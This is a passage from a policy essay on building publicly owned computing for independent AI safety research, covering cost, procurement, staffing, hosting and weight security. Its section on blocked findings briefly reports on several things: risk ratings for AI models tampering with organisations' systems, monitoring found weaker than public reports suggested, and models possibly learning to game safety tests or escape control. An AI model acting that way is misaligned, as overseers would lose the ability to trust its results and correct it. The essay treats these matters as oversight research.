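ASCI owned its machines, and *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024) argues that the government should own AI data centres too, and employ the people who run them. Sitaraman and Pascal say that a government with no alternative to a few companies will pay too much, and could lose an essential service if a company's leaders disagreed with government policy. They also regard safety as a public good in which companies invest too little. Under their proposal, outside non-profit researchers could use the public machines to build and test frontier models. They don't consider the NAIRR pilot truly public, because it relies on donations from the dominant AI firms.

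Lockwood, who had moved from a Department of Energy laboratory to the AI infrastructure industry, answered them almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thinks the government cannot replicate what the industry has built, and that most of the money would go on duplicating infrastructure. He also notes that the Department of Energy and NSF already provide national computing through contractors and suppliers. ASCI also relied on companies to build the computers and contractors to manage the laboratories, while the government owned the machines.

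Sitaraman and Pascal list data centres, models, public data and staff as investments. Chipmaking is not on the list, though Lockwood writes as though they wanted the government to make its own chips, so the two sides are closer than his tone suggests. A programme that bought one or two machines for a single purpose would give researchers much of the independence Sitaraman and Pascal want, with little of the duplication Lockwood objects to.

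Cost is a separate question. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* argues that renting is significantly more expensive than owning in the long run. Isambard-AI's figures show how far this depends on keeping a machine busy. It cost about $290 million, and renting as many GPUs for a year would cost about $95 million at $2 an hour. Suppose that running the machine costs a tenth of its price each year, or $29 million:

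- If every chip is always busy, owning saves $66 million a year and pays for itself in about four and a half years.
- If the chips are busy 59% of the time, the average GAO found at seven laboratories in 1997, renting only the hours needed would cost $56 million a year. Owning then saves $27 million a year and takes nearly 11 years to pay for itself.

Neither ASCI Red nor Summit stayed in service for eleven years. A programme would do best to own enough chips for its steady work and rent more when demand rises for a few weeks.

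The third possibility is to share a machine with a company, as the Department of Energy does on Lux. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, a response to an earlier plan for AI at the department, Lockwood warns that AI developers have little reason to take part. He argues that computer makers exist to help customers, while AI developers want to change society directly, and he quotes Microsoft's chief executive telling investors that the company turns away customers who want raw GPUs for training. He concludes that the department must find ways to help developers achieve their own goals. This may be good advice for a science programme, but safety researchers would then be helping the companies they were supposed to check. A chip maker would be a safer partner, though its customers include AI developers.

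*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes sharing on a far larger scale. The United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs together, at sites with extensive security. Safety researchers might get closer to the leading models there than anywhere else. But Belfield expects that by 2030 such a run could use tens of millions of GPUs and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so safety research alone could not justify the project.

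### A small customer's request for bids

When ASCI began, the government was the supercomputer makers' best-paying customer, which gave it influence over them that it no longer has. Lockwood notes that almost half of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter came from four customers, who bought more than the department's computing programmes could. He infers that a few companies now determine what chip makers design. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reproduces a critic's list that puts Anthropic's computing deals at $500 billion. A $1 billion purchase is 0.2% of that.

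The programme should buy chips that companies already buy, and spend little on development contracts. If it needed something unusual, such as hardware that records a model's internal numbers as it runs, it could look for other customers with the same need. Lockwood suggests this approach for scientific computing and calls CORAL a step in the right direction. Safety institutes in several countries could jointly request such hardware.

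A buyer of standard products can refuse a bad machine. Los Alamos settled for a "best effort" on its physics test because it had no replacement for Blue Mountain. A safety programme could order similar chips from another supplier, so it could more easily enforce its few fixed requirements. It might require the machine to complete a sample training run at a stated speed, stay within the site's power supply and keep any secure section physically separate. Memory, storage and the network could be targets rather than requirements, as they were in much of ASCI's and CORAL's bidding.

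Lockwood also criticises scientists who start by demanding 64-bit arithmetic. He thinks they should start with the result they want and ask how far existing AI chips can get them. The sample training run follows the same principle, because suppliers could use any design that passed it.

### Two suppliers and a short wait

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a programme fixed the amount of computing it would buy and then took 29 months to put it into service, as ASCI did with Red. The purchase would shrink about ninefold relative to the market:

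2.5^(29/12) ≈ 9

The table applies the same growth rate to the time that other public machines took. The market grew at different rates while those machines were being built, so the table shows only the effect such delays would have now.

| Machine | Months to service | Counted from | Fall relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 13 | Announcement | 3-fold |
| Isambard-AI | 20 | Announcement of funding | 5-fold |
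| ASCI Red | 29 | Choice of laboratory | 9-fold |
| Frontier | 59 | Request for proposals | 90-fold |

A machine that has fallen ninefold behind the market can still run the experiment its buyers chose it for, but its results will come from models that are smaller and older than the ones people use. Part of the market's growth comes from companies spending more, which a public buyer cannot match. The rest comes from better chips, which a public buyer can get by choosing them later. The contract could fix the price and the tests at the start and leave the choice of chip until a few months before delivery.

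Lockwood asks what Frontier would have looked like if Oak Ridge had started buying in 2020, with products closer to sale, and still taken delivery in 2022. Isambard-AI, which used a chip already in production, suggests that two years is realistic. His comparison with xAI and Nvidia, which took less than three weeks to get from the first rack to the first job on a very large machine, is less useful because it excludes planning and ordering, which take up much of a public purchase. He accepts that moving faster, with fewer reviews, costs more for the same performance. GAO's findings on ASCI are a reason to keep some of those reviews.

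ASCI bought its two Blue machines from different companies and took delivery in stages. A safety programme that divided 19,000 chips equally between two suppliers would have 9,500 in each machine, too few to finish the large experiment in 90 days. It could instead buy about 12,700 from one supplier and 6,300 from the other. CORAL benefited from having a second supplier, since Summit was running years before Aurora. Researchers who use both machines would have to do extra programming.

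The main machine could arrive in two stages. A few hundred chips in the first months would let researchers prepare their software, as Sandia's programmers did on five cabinets of Red, and the rest could then arrive together. If the programme instead bought a quarter of its chips each year, no single year's purchase would be large enough for the large experiment, and chips of different generations work together poorly.

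### The people and the full budget

ASCI spent about 15% of its money on computers. At the same ratio, a safety programme that bought $1 billion of computers would cost about $6.7 billion in total ($1 billion ÷ 0.15), more than ASCI spent in its first decade, before adjusting for inflation. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the other $5.7 billion would pay for about 1,100 people for ten years.

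ASCI could be a misleading guide, because its programmers had to write much more of their own software. But the estimates for CAISI+ give a similar result. FAS expects CAISI+ to cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setup would be 15% to 19% of the ten-year total, and computers would be only part of the setup cost.

Recruiting staff may be harder than securing funding. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", who would also help the government judge what companies offer it. Lockwood calls workforce the biggest hurdle. He replies that no such staff exist in AI, and that people will keep leaving until the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. In his notes, he suggests planning for constant turnover, as laboratories do with the young researchers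 they hire around each new supercomputer, and arranging sabbaticals and joint appointments with companies.

His objection applies most strongly to a government that wants to compete with the leading developers. Many safety researchers already work for universities and non-profits, so a safety programme could pay most of them through grants and employ only the people who run the machines and help others use them. The nearest precedent is ASCI's university centres, which cost about $5 million a year each. A tenth of the $5.7 billion would support 11 such centres for ten years. Joint appointments would be riskier here than in ordinary science, because someone who expected to return to a developer might hesitate to embarrass it.

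### Choosing a host

ASCI put its machines in the laboratories that would use them. Independent researchers don't share an institution, so the programme would have to choose a host. The table compares three options: a national laboratory, a university consortium and CAISI+. The costs for the national laboratory and CAISI+ come from FAS, and the laboratory's running costs are those of Oak Ridge's open-science computing centre.

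| | National laboratory | University consortium | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Frontier | Isambard-AI | Proposed |
| GPUs | Nearly 40,000 | 5,448 | 128–512 |
| Cost to build | $400–600 million | £225 million | $155–275 million |
| Running cost a year | $200–300 million | — | $67–155 million |
| Best suited to | Very large training runs | Open research | Studying companies' weights |

The laboratories have the most experience with large machines, secret work and outside users, but a safety finding could embarrass the Department of Energy or its suppliers. Lockwood adds that the government often chooses sites for data centres based on politics rather than power, space and cooling.

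A university is better placed to host researchers who want to publish, and Bristol built Isambard-AI quickly. But a single university can be a weak customer, as when IBM gave up its contract for Blue Waters. Hyperdimensional also objects to a machine run by one state, such as California's planned CalCompute, because the state would favour its own researchers and might compete with other states for scarce chips. It adds that few state governments know how to run such a computer. A consortium of universities in several states would avoid the favouritism and could buy its machine through a national laboratory's contract.

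CAISI+ would be far too small for the training experiments. FAS proposes a modest cluster because the centre would mainly test finished models and would send less sensitive work to the national laboratories. The schedule looks optimistic, because construction of the secure building would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan and FAS expects full capacity from about the 18th month. FAS also says that no existing data centre is secure enough to serve as a model.

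These hosts suit different work, so the programme could use more than one. A consortium or the civilian side of a national laboratory could host the two training machines, and a small secure centre like CAISI+ could hold companies' model weights.

### Dividing the time

ASCI's largest computers spent much of their time on small jobs. A programme with two machines could keep large and small jobs apart. The 90-day experiment would use nearly all of the larger machine. Two a year would take half its time, and the other half would be enough for about 20 of the shorter six-run experiments if the machine were never idle.

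The smaller machine would supply up to 55 million GPU-hours a year for testing, interpretability and retraining. A tenth of that, reserved for urgent work, would cover 550 awards the size of Britain's Gateway awards and could let researchers study a worrying new model within days of its release.

INCITE is a model for protecting researchers from the customer, because the Department of Energy reserves only part of the machines' time for its own mission. On the safety machines, the official responsible for the yearly judgement could direct 30% of the time and an independent panel could award 60%, so that a critic of the government's tests would not have to ask the testers for computing time.

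Lockwood recommends choosing reviewers from outside government research because most AI expertise is outside it, and government scientists may approve ideas that AI specialists already know to be flawed. He would also decide quickly and accept that more projects would fail. But many of the best-qualified reviewers work for AI developers. They could comment on whether an experiment would work, but should not vote on projects that examine their employer's models or a competitor's.

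### Who can block a finding

ASCI's university centres and INCITE's users could publish freely because they studied their own subjects with their own software. Researchers who study a closed model rely on its developer for information, and the developer will want a say in what becomes public. METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests AI models, encountered this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

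In August Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had raised, from "very low" to "low", its rating of the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it. The report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than any Anthropic had released and that its staff used heavily. No outsider could have tested Model 2 without the company's permission, even with enough computing power to do so.

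Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone with only the public report could not have discovered. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's own account and did not test the models.

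The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning, and its public report said this had not yet happened. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed the warning threshold.

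METR had much wider access for this work and could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could still redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good safety reason, but the same redactions also protect the company's business, and readers cannot judge which purpose mattered more.

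In October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and desks, and it has no veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A public machine could not provide such access by itself, but METR's staff can keep it only as long as Anthropic allows.

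*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why trusted reviewers are not enough. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and good scores on a company's tests may only mean that the model learned to game them in training. Financial auditors can check private accounts against agreed rules, but safety reviewers have to use judgement, which other researchers cannot challenge or improve without seeing the evidence.

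The programme's agreements with developers could build on METR's terms. A company would have a fixed number of days to ask researchers to remove listed kinds of information, but could not change the conclusions. Researchers could always disclose that a redaction had affected the evidence for a finding. When the two sides disagreed, someone who worked for neither the company nor the programme's official customer would decide.

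### Obtaining and protecting company weights

Safety researchers would need AI developers to give them model weights, and a $1 billion purchase of chips would give the programme little influence over those developers. OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but for classified government work.

A government could also use the law. Belfield expects that independent tests before a model's release would require structured access and perhaps the weights. He suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept this oversight. Such a rule would be much stronger than anything a customer could demand, but much harder to pass. FAS is more cautious and asks the White House to study whether new legal powers are necessary.

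Companies will reasonably ask whether the weights would be safe. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security, from SL1 to SL5. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached SL3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. FAS wants SL5 for its secure cluster, which would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attacks by hostile states. The weights could be safer in such a cluster than at the companies that made them. FAS accepts that if the government failed to build one, keeping weights at the centre would carry an unacceptable risk of theft.

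Small research groups are not a safe alternative. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive in either incident, but it called both near-misses.

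Researchers could therefore send their experiments to the secure centre instead of receiving copies of the weights. They would prepare their programs on an open model, and the centre's staff would run them on the closed one and check the results before releasing them. A cluster of 512 GPUs could supply about 4.5 million GPU-hours a year, plenty for interpretability and for retraining many models. The centre would need separate hardware, since switching one machine between open and secret work, as ASCI did with Red, would be a poor defence against a hostile state. The centre could also allow tests involving weapons information, which INCITE's rules forbid.

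### Research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also helps developers build stronger models. For example, an AI agent that is good at finding ways to correct a model's faults may also be good at other AI research. The publication rule that AI Futures Project proposes for companies would not solve this problem, because a public programme would publish its research anyway and so give any improvement to every developer at once.

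Before awarding any computing time, when nobody yet has a result to defend, the panel could ask what a project could reveal about risk and who else would benefit from the method. It would reject projects whose main product would be a better model. In mixed cases, researchers could publish the finding and hold back the code or training data for a fixed period.

Other scientists cannot repeat an experiment if its details are secret. The secure centre could reduce this problem by letting a second group repeat the work there. The panel would also have to apply the same standard to the programme as to companies. If the programme could withhold a method because it might help developers, the panel could hardly object when Anthropic gave the same reason.

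### Replacing the machines

The 15% that ASCI spent on computers paid for a decade of overlapping purchases. A safety programme that spent all $1 billion at the start would have nothing left for replacements. It could hold back half and begin with about 9,500 chips, all in one machine, which would lengthen the 90-day experiment to nearly four months. Or it could spend a second $1 billion after five years, raising the total from $6.7 billion to $7.7 billion if the staff stayed the same size.

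Either plan depends on steady funding. Lockwood cites budget swings of 8% as evidence that the government lacks long-term commitment, and thinks the uncertainty drives away staff and partners. FAS recommends that Congress authorise CAISI+ for five years and fund it several years at a time. The programme's first contract could also include an option for a second machine, with a "go/no-go" decision like CORAL's before the supplier builds it.

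Even with secure funding, the programme would fall behind the market. If the market kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be almost 100 times larger after five years, and a second $1 billion would match only the part of that growth that came from better chips. Planning for each replacement should therefore start again from an experiment that the existing machines cannot finish in time, not from the length of the queue. If safety researchers could not name such an experiment, the money would be better spent on people or on access to closed models.
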